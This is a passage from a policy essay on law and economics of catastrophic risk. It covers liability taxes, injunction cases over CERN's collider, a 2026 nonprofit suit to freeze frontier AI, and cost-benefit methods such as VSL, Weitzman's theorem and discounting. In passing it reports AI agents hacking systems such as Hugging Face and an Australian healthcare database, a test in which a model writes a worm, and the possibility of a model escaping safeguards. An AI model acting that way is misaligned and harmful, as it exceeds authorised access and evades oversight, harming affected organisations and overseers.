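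Viscusi and Zeckhauser reach a similar result without a cap. The responsible firm would be strictly liable for all damage and would have to show it could pay for an accident as large as the worst the industry had experienced. It would also pay a tax equal to the expected damage beyond its own resources. For the earlier firm worth $100 billion, with a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of causing $10 trillion in harm, the tax would be $9.9 billion a year ($9.9 trillion ÷ 1,000). The $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would cut the tax by almost $5 billion, so the firm would buy it.

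They suggest setting the tax by asking insurers or rival firms to bid for a small share of the excess damage, such as 5 percent. The tax would be 20 times the lowest bid. This is a clever way to make bidders back their estimates with money, but the bidders may be judgment-proof too. Five percent of $9.9 trillion is $495 billion. A bidder worth $50 billion would go bankrupt before paying that much, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year. If it bid that amount, the tax would be $1 billion, about a tenth of what it should be. Auctioning a 0.1 percent share would work better, because the bidder would owe at most $9.9 billion. No auction could price the risk of extinction, because the winner would never have to pay.

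A fee or tax can still give a company a reason to avoid causing human extinction, provided that officials set it some other way, because the company pays it beforehand. Trout's fee and Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax both have this advantage over any award of damages. They differ mainly in what happens when a company has more assets than its insurance policy requires. Viscusi and Zeckhauser would let the victims claim the rest of the company's assets, which is fairer to the victims and a better deterrent.

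### When lawsuits make a catastrophe more likely

Less liability would sometimes make people safer. *Litigating Catastrophe* proposes three questions for identifying these cases: whether regulators are already dealing with the risk, whether the defendant creates the risk or reduces it, and whether the suit addresses the underlying cause. By these tests, the suits against oil companies over rising seas are probably useful. When the Note appeared in 2022, its author considered federal climate regulation a failure, and the suits targeted companies that sold the fuels responsible. Even a failed suit might keep public attention on the problem for years.

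Suits against the US Forest Service over deliberate fires that escape do badly on all three tests. Suppose such a fire causes an average of $1 million in damage to neighbours but prevents $5 million in damage from later wildfires. If the Forest Service must pay for the damage from its own fire but not for the wildfires, it saves money by not setting the fire.

The evidence for this effect is mixed. Studies of private landowners found that stricter liability led to fewer deliberate fires, but also to fewer fires escaping, so the landowners who still lit them may have taken more care. The Note found no study of the Forest Service itself, which may have its damages paid by the Treasury instead of from its own budget. It still concludes that courts should rarely hold anyone liable for trying to reduce a catastrophic risk, because even slight over-deterrence could do great harm.

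AI developers both create risks and reduce them. The researchers in the earlier example asked a model to write a computer worm to find out whether the model was dangerous, much as the Forest Service lights small fires to prevent large ones. Ordinary law can make the company pay if the worm escapes, but it can also make the company pay if it skips the test and the released model causes the same damage, so the company still has a reason to test. SB 3444 would have put developers in the Forest Service's position, owing full damages for a test that injured 20 people but nothing for a catastrophe that the test could have prevented.

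Outside testers have a stronger case for limited liability than developers do. The auditors that Illinois now requires will not share the profits from a successful model, and the threat of a ruinous lawsuit could drive them away or make them avoid the most revealing tests. Legislators could limit careful auditors' liability and require the developer to compensate anyone a test injures.

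## Can a court stop an activity because it might cause a catastrophe?

Damages, fees and compulsory insurance make a dangerous activity more expensive, but a company willing to pay can continue. A court can go further and issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Several AI bills would give officials a new power to block a model, but judges have had a more general power to stop harmful conduct for centuries. People who fear a catastrophe have asked judges several times to use that power, so far without success.

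### What a claimant has to show

In an American federal court, a claimant needs standing. The claimant must show that they have personally been injured or are threatened with injury, that the defendant's conduct is the cause, and that a court order would probably prevent or repair the injury. The claimant also needs a legal right that the defendant is violating or about to violate.

A full trial can take years, so people who fear a disaster usually want a preliminary injunction, which stops the activity until the trial is over. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a case about whales and naval sonar, the US Supreme Court said that anyone seeking one must show that they are likely to win and that they are likely, not just possibly going, to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. They must also show that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order.

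These tests make it hard to stop an activity that has a small chance of killing everyone. The harm would be irreparable and would outweigh any company's losses from a delay, but a 1-in-10,000 chance is not "likely". A lesser obstacle is that courts usually turn away people whose complaint is one they share with the whole public, though being killed is a concrete injury however many other people die too.

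A low probability of harm to each person is less of an obstacle in court when the risks to different people are independent. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court let an environmental group challenge a rule on an ozone-depleting pesticide, although by one estimate each person had only a 1-in-200,000 chance of getting a nonfatal skin cancer as a result. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would get cancer. A 1-in-200,000 chance of human extinction would kill about as many members on average. But as with the robots that share a software fault, the harm would be much harder to prove, because the group could not say that any member would probably die.

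Courts occasionally forbid conduct just because it is dangerous. The law professor Eric Johnson collects examples in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). In one, from 1946, a Kentucky mining company was removing the underground pillars of coal that supported a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to stop the work because a landslide would hit a passing train only through an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed, declaring that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this would also forbid running the trains, since that puts lives at some risk too. The case better supports a narrower rule, that a court may act against an unlikely disaster when everyone understands how it would happen and whom it would kill.

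### Sancho v. US Department of Energy

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) before it started running. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses the LHC to smash protons together in a ring under the French-Swiss border. Sancho and Wagner alleged that the collisions could destroy the Earth by creating a tiny black hole that swallowed it, a "strangelet" that converted ordinary matter into another kind, or hypothetical particles called magnetic monopoles that set off a runaway reaction.

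Sancho and Wagner sued CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action" in advance. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the American role was too small to qualify. The United States had contributed $531 million, about 9 percent of the construction cost, and earlier courts had found even 10 percent too little. It was also only a non-voting observer on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor therefore dismissed the case that September without deciding whether the collider was safe. She acknowledged that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics.

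Wagner appealed and lost again in August 2010, when the collider had already been running at record energies for months. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found that he failed every part of the test for standing. A "speculative fear of future harm" was not an injury. The American agencies' failure to write a report would not cause the Earth's destruction. And Wagner had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no order could bind CERN.

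Only the first of these reasons concerns the danger. Wagner would have lost on the other two even if the collider had been certain to destroy the planet, because he had effectively sued a minor sponsor. A company that ran the dangerous activity itself could not rely on them. Winning would have achieved little anyway, since the Act would have required only a pause while the agencies wrote their study.

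Suing in Europe was no easier. A Swiss court dismissed a claim against CERN because a treaty gives it immunity in Switzerland, and the European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request in a short email that gave no reasons.

### The German Constitutional Court's decision of 2010

A German woman living in Zurich tried to get around CERN's immunity by suing Germany, one of its member states. She warned that, in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left. She wanted the government to press CERN to keep the collider at energies that older machines had already used, at least until someone disproved her warning empirically. Two lower courts refused her request, and in February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint (BVerfG 2010).

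The judges did not treat the low probability as a reason to reject the claim. Nor did they make her wait for a full trial, since she would permanently lose her rights if she turned out to be correct. They also confirmed that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could have apocalyptic consequences, current science must be able to rule them out for practical purposes. If there is still serious scientific discussion of a comprehensible way the project could cause such a disaster, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the project.

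The claimant lost because she had not coherently explained how the disaster would happen. Some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished, and nobody had worked them out even in outline. The judges said a claimant could not rely on a general distrust of physics or on a chain of events that nobody could check independently, and could not simply demand that the government refute a warning. This requirement applied however large the feared harm was, because otherwise anybody could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. Nuclear power was different because everyone agreed that the radioactivity was deadly and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it.

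The judges also left the scientific dispute to the government. They would check that officials had considered all the tenable views, but would not choose between them. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), they noted that the "overwhelming scientific opinion" was that there was no danger. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* describes a later German ruling that also rejected a challenge to the collider, relying on CERN's safety reports.

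The German approach separates how likely a disaster is from how well the claimant can explain it. This improves on the approach of American judges, who tend to combine the two by calling a fear "speculative". Under the German rule, a claimant could win with a well-supported account of an unlikely catastrophe, but not with a vivid, unexplained fear.

### Experts who all belong to the field

Relying on scientific opinion is harder when the scientists want the experiment to go ahead. Johnson observes that the experts in the collider dispute were mostly "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives". Everyone who wrote the two main papers on the black hole risk had ties to CERN. Johnson thinks it would be a scandal if a drug company tried to sell a medicine based on its own employees' assurances.

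American judges can exclude unreliable expert evidence under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), but its criteria don't help much here. One is whether anyone can test the expert's theory, and the only direct test was to switch on the collider. Another is whether the field generally accepts the theory, but the claimants' complaint was that the field had misjudged its own risk. Johnson also found that cost-benefit analysis, which Judge Richard Posner had tried on an earlier collider, gave no reliable answer.

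He suggests that judges should ask how likely the scientists are to be wrong, by examining four things:

- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly;
- whether the work could contain ordinary mistakes in its data, calculations or assumptions;
- whether groupthink or fear of disapproval could have silenced doubts;
- whether money, ambition or career worries could have influenced the conclusions.

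CERN does poorly on these questions. In 1999 physicists said that no foreseeable accelerator could make a black hole, but two years later theorists showed that the LHC might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, until a respected physicist questioned the theory behind that argument. By 2008 the main argument was that dangerous black holes would already have destroyed certain dense stars. It depended on observations of eight white dwarfs, and the only source cited for five of them was a single paper. A safety review for an earlier American collider had described a calculated risk of up to 1 in 5,000 of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew that judgment after a critic objected.

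Judges and lawyers can investigate all this by reading emails and questioning witnesses, without mastering particle physics. But they would learn only whether the assurances were reliable, not whether the collider was dangerous. An independent panel might have reached the same conclusion as CERN. The critics' theories were also new, and nearly all frontier research would do badly on the first question. Johnson takes no position on whether a judge should have stopped the LHC.

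His questions are more useful for deciding whether to order an independent review. The physicist Francesco Calogero proposed having one team assess a risk as objectively as possible while another tried to prove the experiment was dangerous. Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who doubted CERN's analysis, suggested raising the collider's energy in small steps. A judge could order either measure without deciding who was right about black holes.

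### When the safety analysis is less reliable than the risk is small

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a mathematical reason to distrust very reassuring numbers. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

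X means that the catastrophe happens, and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

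A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. A safety argument for the earlier American collider took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of error overall. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that nobody could have observed the alternative. Nobody corrected this until the collider had been running for five years.

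Very small risk estimates are especially hard for a court to use. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist spoke of a black hole risk below 1 in 10^40. A judge can learn almost nothing from that figure, because the chance that the physicist has made a mistake is so much larger.

However, the calculation also depends on the chance of catastrophe if the report is wrong, which Ord and colleagues accept is usually the hardest part to estimate. If that chance were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be about 1.1 in a billion, barely above the report's figure. A flawed proof of safety does not make an activity dangerous, so a claimant still has to give the court some reason to think that a catastrophe is plausible, much as the German judges required.

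Independent arguments reduce the problem. CERN's 2008 analysis made three. The first was that any black holes would evaporate. The second was that if they didn't, they would be unable to lose their electric charge, which would make them easier to rule out. The third was that even if both of those arguments were wrong, the survival of dense stars would show that the black holes were harmless. If each argument had a 1-in-100 chance of being wrong and the errors were unrelated, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. But the arguments came from the same two authors and relied on some of the same physics, so the true chance is probably higher.

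Ord and colleagues calculated how low the risk of disaster from CERN's collider would have to be to be acceptable. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths requires a risk below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and wanted more analysis before CERN proceeded.

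### Decisions that relax the test, and later limits

Some American judges have said that the more serious a threatened harm is, the less likely it has to be for a court to hear the case. In *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), the claimants argued that a federal plan to limit logging in a Montana forest would leave more fuel for a severe wildfire. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that "the more drastic the injury", the smaller the increase in probability a claimant needs for standing, the right to bring a case. The court found that the claimants had standing but rejected their challenge to the plan.

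The Supreme Court cited *Glickman* in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which states wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Court decided by five votes to four that Massachusetts had standing to sue because rising seas were already taking its coastal land. Massachusetts could sue even though regulation would slow the damage only slightly and the whole world shared the problem. "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real," the majority wrote. But the Court gave Massachusetts special consideration as a state, and it only required the agency to reconsider its refusal to regulate, without ordering anyone to stop emitting greenhouse gases.

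*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) points the other way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, although it knew this was uncertain. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the assumption, partly because the Commission had deliberately overestimated other releases. It said judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Ord and colleagues' argument is a good reason not to round small risks down to zero, but *Baltimore Gas* allows an agency to round them down if it admits the uncertainty and explains its choice.

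Later decisions have mostly made standing harder to get. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., said in 2007 that claimants must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court required a future injury to be "certainly impending", though it noted that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk". In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court confirmed that people may seek an injunction against a future harm if the risk is imminent and substantial enough, but it has never defined any of these standards as a numerical probability.

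Young people suing over climate change have found the test for standing very hard to meet. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a challenge by 22 of them to three presidential orders, according to ELR's *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026) reports that the judges considered the injuries too speculative to trace to the orders and the remedy beyond a court's powers. The same court dismissed a suit by 18 minors who said the EPA discriminated against them by giving less weight to future benefits. They failed all three parts of the test, according to Adler's *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis*.

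### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in a California state court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported the next day that no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

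Suing in a state court avoids the federal rules on standing. California's Unfair Competition Law requires private claimants to have lost money or property, but the state's supreme court decided in 2023 that staff time an organisation spends on countering a harmful practice can count. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits say they have diverted resources from other work to address the threat from AI. In California, a few hundred hours of staff time may be a better injury to plead than the risk of human extinction. The same argument would probably fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court said in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing through its own spending.

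The nonprofits also have to show that the companies are acting unlawfully or unfairly. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems, which is close to California's definition of a nuisance. That definition fits an AI agent that hacks a website much better than a model that nobody has trained yet. The companies could argue that the legislature considered these dangers in SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than prohibit the activity. But California courts generally protect a business practice from this kind of claim only if another law clearly permits it, and requiring companies to report a risk doesn't permit them to create it.

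Their evidence is much better than the collider claimants' was. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face hack and describes later incidents, such as AI agents getting into an Australian government healthcare database. It also quotes the companies' leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and the company told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Courts can usually use a company's own statements against it. Johnson worried that insiders would play down a danger to protect their work, but these insiders have said the danger is large.

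For the same reason, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses the worry that lowering the bar for very large harms would let people stop almost anything by predicting the end of the world. It points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair answer for AI as a whole, but a judge has to consider what a particular order would change, and Amodei's 25 percent covers every company and country over many years.

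Suppose, using invented figures, that the total chance of extinction from AI is 10 percent and one company's next training run accounts for a hundredth of it, or 1 in 1,000. If there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would soon create the same danger anyway, stopping the run reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would still save 800,000 lives on average. But stopping the run could increase the risk if the rival is more reckless than the company that stopped. Suing five developers together makes it less likely that a rival will take over, though an order would not bind Chinese companies.

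A narrower suit would be easier to win. A business that an AI agent had already hacked would have a proven injury and a known cause, and would only need to show that it might well be hacked again. It could ask the court to keep the developer's agents off the open internet until outsiders had tested their safeguards. California's attorney general and some of the state's local prosecutors could seek similar orders under the Unfair Competition Law without showing any injury of their own.

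Anyone trying to stop a training run would have more trouble. Outsiders often don't know that a run has started, and the company holds the evidence about its dangers. Claimants could sensibly begin by asking for the company's risk assessments and time for independent experts to examine them before training continues. A judge might then allow the run in stages, with tests in between, as Plaga suggested for the collider. Claimants who want a quick order must usually also post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. No nonprofit could afford the full bond for a six-month halt at five of the world's richest companies.

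### Should judges make this decision?

The most obvious objection is that judges can't tell whether a model is dangerous any better than they could check the physics of black holes, and a mistake in either direction could have serious consequences. But AI cases would more often depend on evidence that judges already know how to assess, such as security logs, failed tests and warnings from employees.

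Judges also have weaker democratic authority than legislators. One judge in San Francisco could halt an industry whose products hundreds of millions of people use, after hearing only from the parties to the case. California judges can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would involve them in complex economic policy, and the companies will probably ask them to refuse. Johnson answers that if courts always decline such cases, scientists and companies will decide for themselves how much risk to impose on everyone else.

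How far a court should defer depends on whether another part of government has already assessed the risk. In *Baltimore Gas* a public agency had studied the waste and held hearings, and in the German case the government had assessed the collider. AI training runs in the United States don't need government approval, so a judge who declines to act is often deferring to the company. That is a good reason to order tests, disclosure or a short delay when claimants can explain a serious danger and support it with evidence. It is a much weaker reason to order an indefinite freeze, because the judge would have to act as the industry's regulator to decide when to lift it.

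## How can regulators weigh a disaster that has never happened?

A regulator has more time and staff than a judge, but no more past catastrophes to study. American agencies normally judge a safety rule by cost-benefit analysis, comparing its cost with the value of the lives it would save. They can use accident records to estimate how many deaths a car safety rule would prevent, but there are no such records for human extinction, so that estimate needs another basis.

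### What a 1-in-10,000 reduction is worth

Federal agencies now put the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $13 million. The United States has about 340 million people, so cutting the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000 would save 34,000 American lives on average. At $13 million each, those lives are worth about $440 billion, not counting people in other countries or future generations.

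Put another way, each American would pay $1,300 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. The VSL comes from choices of roughly this kind, such as the extra pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. The arithmetic is less trustworthy for large changes in risk. By the same method, cutting the risk by 10 percentage points would be worth $1.3 million to each person, which most people couldn't pay.

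In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the US government spends far too little on prevention. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Toby Ord's estimates for AI (10 percent), engineered pandemics (3 percent) and full-scale nuclear war (5 percent) gives a 17 percent chance of such a catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in a global catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

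They propose a programme that includes vaccine research, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they think it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even at a VSL of $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7 percent a year for ten years, because the benefits come later than the costs, they are worth $646 billion. Americans who are already alive would receive about 80 percent of that benefit.

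The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and saying that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This restates the claim more than it supports it. But the programme would pay for itself even if it cut the risk by only about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the risk they assume. For pandemics, they also have a fallback argument that doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 points would justify spending $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost.

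There is no such fallback for AI. It accounts for more than half of the assumed risk but gets at most $10 billion, and the programme only funds research. A rule that blocked or delayed models would also deprive the public of any benefits from those models, so a regulator can learn little about such a rule from the favourable result for the whole programme.

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on the argument from future generations, because voters would reject the extreme sacrifices it could impose on living people. They would still give it a limited role in projects such as refuges, which governments could fund if enough people were willing to pay for them.

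### Posner's collider calculation

Judge Richard Posner, a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried the same approach earlier in *Catastrophe* (2004). One of his examples was an American collider, older than CERN's, that some people feared would destroy the Earth. He counted 6 billion living people and an arbitrary 6 billion future ones, valued each life at $50,000, and so put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster each year, which made the expected loss $60 million a year. He guessed that the experiments were worth $250 million a year. After construction and running costs, that left a modest surplus over the collider's lifetime, but subtracting the expected loss from extinction turned the surplus into a small loss.

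The law professor Jonathan Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, reviewed Posner's book favourably but found many of its estimates crude. He notes that Posner himself called his figure for the benefits a "wild guess". Posner chose $50,000 per life because people will pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events, although he recognised that economic theory does not support such a low value. He wanted to show that precautions could be worthwhile even at that value. At the $7 million the government used at the time, the 6 billion living people alone would be worth $42 quadrillion and the expected loss would be $4.2 billion a year. *The Black Hole Case* repeats the calculation at $5 million per life and finds the result "extremely unfavorable" for particle accelerators.

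But the result depends just as much on the 1-in-10-million figure. If the chance were 1 in 100 billion, the expected loss at $7 million per life would be only $420,000 a year, and the collider would pass easily. Posner's method can identify which estimate matters most but doesn't provide a way to make that estimate.

Multiplying a disaster's probability by the losses it would cause can also show that a safety limit is too strict. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a requirement that the yearly risk be far below 1 in 10^15, and accepts that this may be too strict under some forms of cost-benefit analysis. It is too strict if only people alive today count, because even with every human life valued at $13 million, a yearly risk of 1 in 10^15 that everyone dies amounts to an expected loss of about $100 a year. Anyone who wants a limit that strict has to rely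 on the value of future generations.

### When nobody knows the probability

Some economists think it is a mistake to put a probability on an unprecedented disaster. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some events, such as a European war, there was no scientific basis for calculating a probability. John Kay and Mervyn King take this view of pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots". When no probability can be calculated, which decision theorists call deep uncertainty, an agency cannot do a cost-benefit analysis.

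Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls deep uncertainty an incoherent idea for policymakers. Someone who takes the New York subway to work may say that nobody can know the chance of a terrorist attack, but would stay at home if the chance seemed high. Every choice involves a rough judgment of the odds, including an official's choice to do nothing about a danger.

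Phillips-Robins supports this with a Dutch book argument. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a disaster happens, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Whoever sells them both tickets makes 20 cents whatever happens. People can avoid such losses only by keeping their judgments consistent with the rules of probability. The usual objection is that a sensible person can refuse to bet on outlandish events. Phillips-Robins replies that a regulator can't refuse, because society will bear the result of whichever policy the regulator chooses.

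This argument shows that officials cannot avoid using probabilities, but not that they know what those probabilities are. The political theorist Jon Elster points out that a political scientist could be made to give odds on whether Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the answer. Phillips-Robins thinks the remedy is to make better estimates, but for some catastrophes that may take longer than regulators have.

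Regulators can often decide without a precise estimate of how much a measure would reduce a risk. In a break-even analysis, they work out how large the reduction would have to be for the measure to be worth its cost. Suppose that delaying new frontier models by three months would cost Americans $100 billion in lost benefits. At $13 million per life, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 44,000. Regulators then only have to judge whether the true reduction is above or below that threshold.

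*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) shows how this can settle a question even when forecasters disagree. It compares the benefits of scientific research with the danger that someone will use it to cause a biological catastrophe. Experts' forecasts imply that such catastrophes would add 0.0385 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of dying. Forecasts by "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, imply 0.0021 points, about 18 times less. The danger would cancel all the benefits at 0.16 points, equivalent to a catastrophe that killed half of humanity every 320 years. Both forecasts are well below that, so a government can continue to fund science without deciding which is right. On the experts' figures, though, the danger cancels about 28 percent of the benefit, which is a good reason to spend money on making research safer.

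A break-even analysis is less useful when nobody knows whether a measure would increase or reduce the risk. Knowing the 1-in-44,000 break-even threshold would not help if a three-month delay might let a more reckless rival take the lead.

It can also make almost any precaution look worthwhile if the claimed stakes are high enough. Phillips-Robins suggests treating very large claims with more suspicion than modest ones. An estimate that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, but an estimate that it will save billions probably contains an error. In some statistical models, an official should expect less value from a policy as its claimed benefit rises. Phillips-Robins would therefore require agencies to explain in words why a policy should work whenever the case for it relies on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. For AI, that might mean describing how a model could escape and which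 safeguard would stop it.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found in his "dismal theorem" that the expected loss can be infinite under two assumptions. One is that the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. The other is that the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse.

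A simplified example shows how the two combine. Suppose that halving everyone's income does 1 unit of harm, a second halving does another 2, a third another 4, and so on. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a disaster will halve incomes at least once.

- **Thin tail:** each further halving is a quarter as likely as the one before. The successive halvings add 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on to the expected harm, which comes to 0.002 in total.
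- **Fat tail:** each further halving is half as likely as the one before. Every halving adds 0.001, and because there is no last one, the total is infinite.

In the second case, society should give up nearly everything it has to remove the risk. Weitzman thought fat tails would be common because people have limited data about rare events and can't rule out that the true danger is much worse than it looks. His main example was climate change. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has a 5 percent chance of causing more than 5°C of warming. If the distribution is normal, there is little chance of more than about 6°C. If the distribution has a fat tail, the chance of more than 10°C is above 1 percent.

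The economist William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and people dread losing their last dollars without limit. People with those preferences would spend almost their whole income to avoid even a tiny chance of an asteroid destroying humanity, and nobody behaves like that. Nordhaus also argued that a climate catastrophe would require several things to go wrong together, since even if the climate proved unusually sensitive, governments could learn this and cut emissions faster.

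Nordhaus is right that the infinity should not be taken literally. Extinction is the worst that can happen to the people alive, and they accept small risks of death every day. But an analyst who limits the harm has to choose the limit. In the fat-tailed example, the expected harm is 0.01 if the analyst stops after ten halvings and 0.02 after twenty, so the choice matters fairly little. If each halving is instead 70 percent as likely as the one before, stopping after twenty instead of ten multiplies the expected harm by 30. An agency can check for this by repeating its calculation with different limits, and if the policy passes with all of them, the theorem is no obstacle to adopting it.

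Nordhaus's second reply works better for climate change than for some other dangers. Governments can watch temperatures rise for decades, but an engineered virus or an escaped AI model might leave them little time to learn.

### Discounting distant disasters

Economists discount future costs and benefits because money invested today grows and people prefer good things sooner. Over a century or more, the choice of discount rate can matter more than any estimate of the danger. The table shows what preventing a future loss of $100 trillion is worth today.

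| Years until the loss | At 7% a year | At 3% a year | At 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $51 trillion | $74 trillion | $82 trillion |
| 100 | $115 billion | $5.2 trillion | $14 trillion |
| 200 | $133 million | $271 billion | $1.9 trillion |

At 7 percent, a government should not pay even $150 million today to prevent a certain loss of $100 trillion in 200 years.

The White House's instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, known as Circular A-4, used rates of 7 and 3 percent from 2003 to 2023 and have used them again since 2025. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, explains that the government took these rates roughly from private markets. Britain uses a formula instead:

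Discount rate = time preference + (sensitivity to income × growth rate)

The British government discounts future benefits by 3.5 percent a year. This rate is the sum of 1.5 percent for time preference and 2 percent for expected growth multiplied by a sensitivity to income of 1. The growth part assumes that later generations will be richer and need the money less. That reasoning fails for the disasters that matter most here, because their survivors would be poorer. The Treasury attributes one point of the 1.5 percent to the risk of catastrophe. This makes sense for a new road, which would be useless if a catastrophe destroyed the country. But if the government also used it to discount the benefits of preventing the catastrophe, it would spend less on distant safety as the world became more dangerous.

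Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, asked the government to use a discount rate of zero for some irreversible effects. The rate has to stay above zero for most purposes, since at zero a permanent benefit of $1 a year would be worth more than any finite cost. A lower rate for the distant future is easier to defend, because nobody knows what interest rates will be in a century. When an analyst averages the present value of a distant benefit across possible rates, most of the average comes from the low rates, because the high ones shrink the benefit to almost nothing.

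Disputes over the discount rate matter much less for disasters that could happen soon. Shulman and Thornley's programme passes a cost-benefit test at a 7 percent discount rate because they count only one decade's risk. Anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years can accept almost any of the usual rates.

### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysis usually evaluates one project at a time. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can go wrong when a society faces several catastrophes, because the projects to prevent them affect one another. Even if each project is worthwhile on its own, carrying out all of them may be a mistake.

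Suppose there are five unrelated catastrophes. People would give up 30 percent of their income permanently to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 20 percent of whatever income is left. In Martin and Pindyck's model, society should choose the group of projects with the highest value of:

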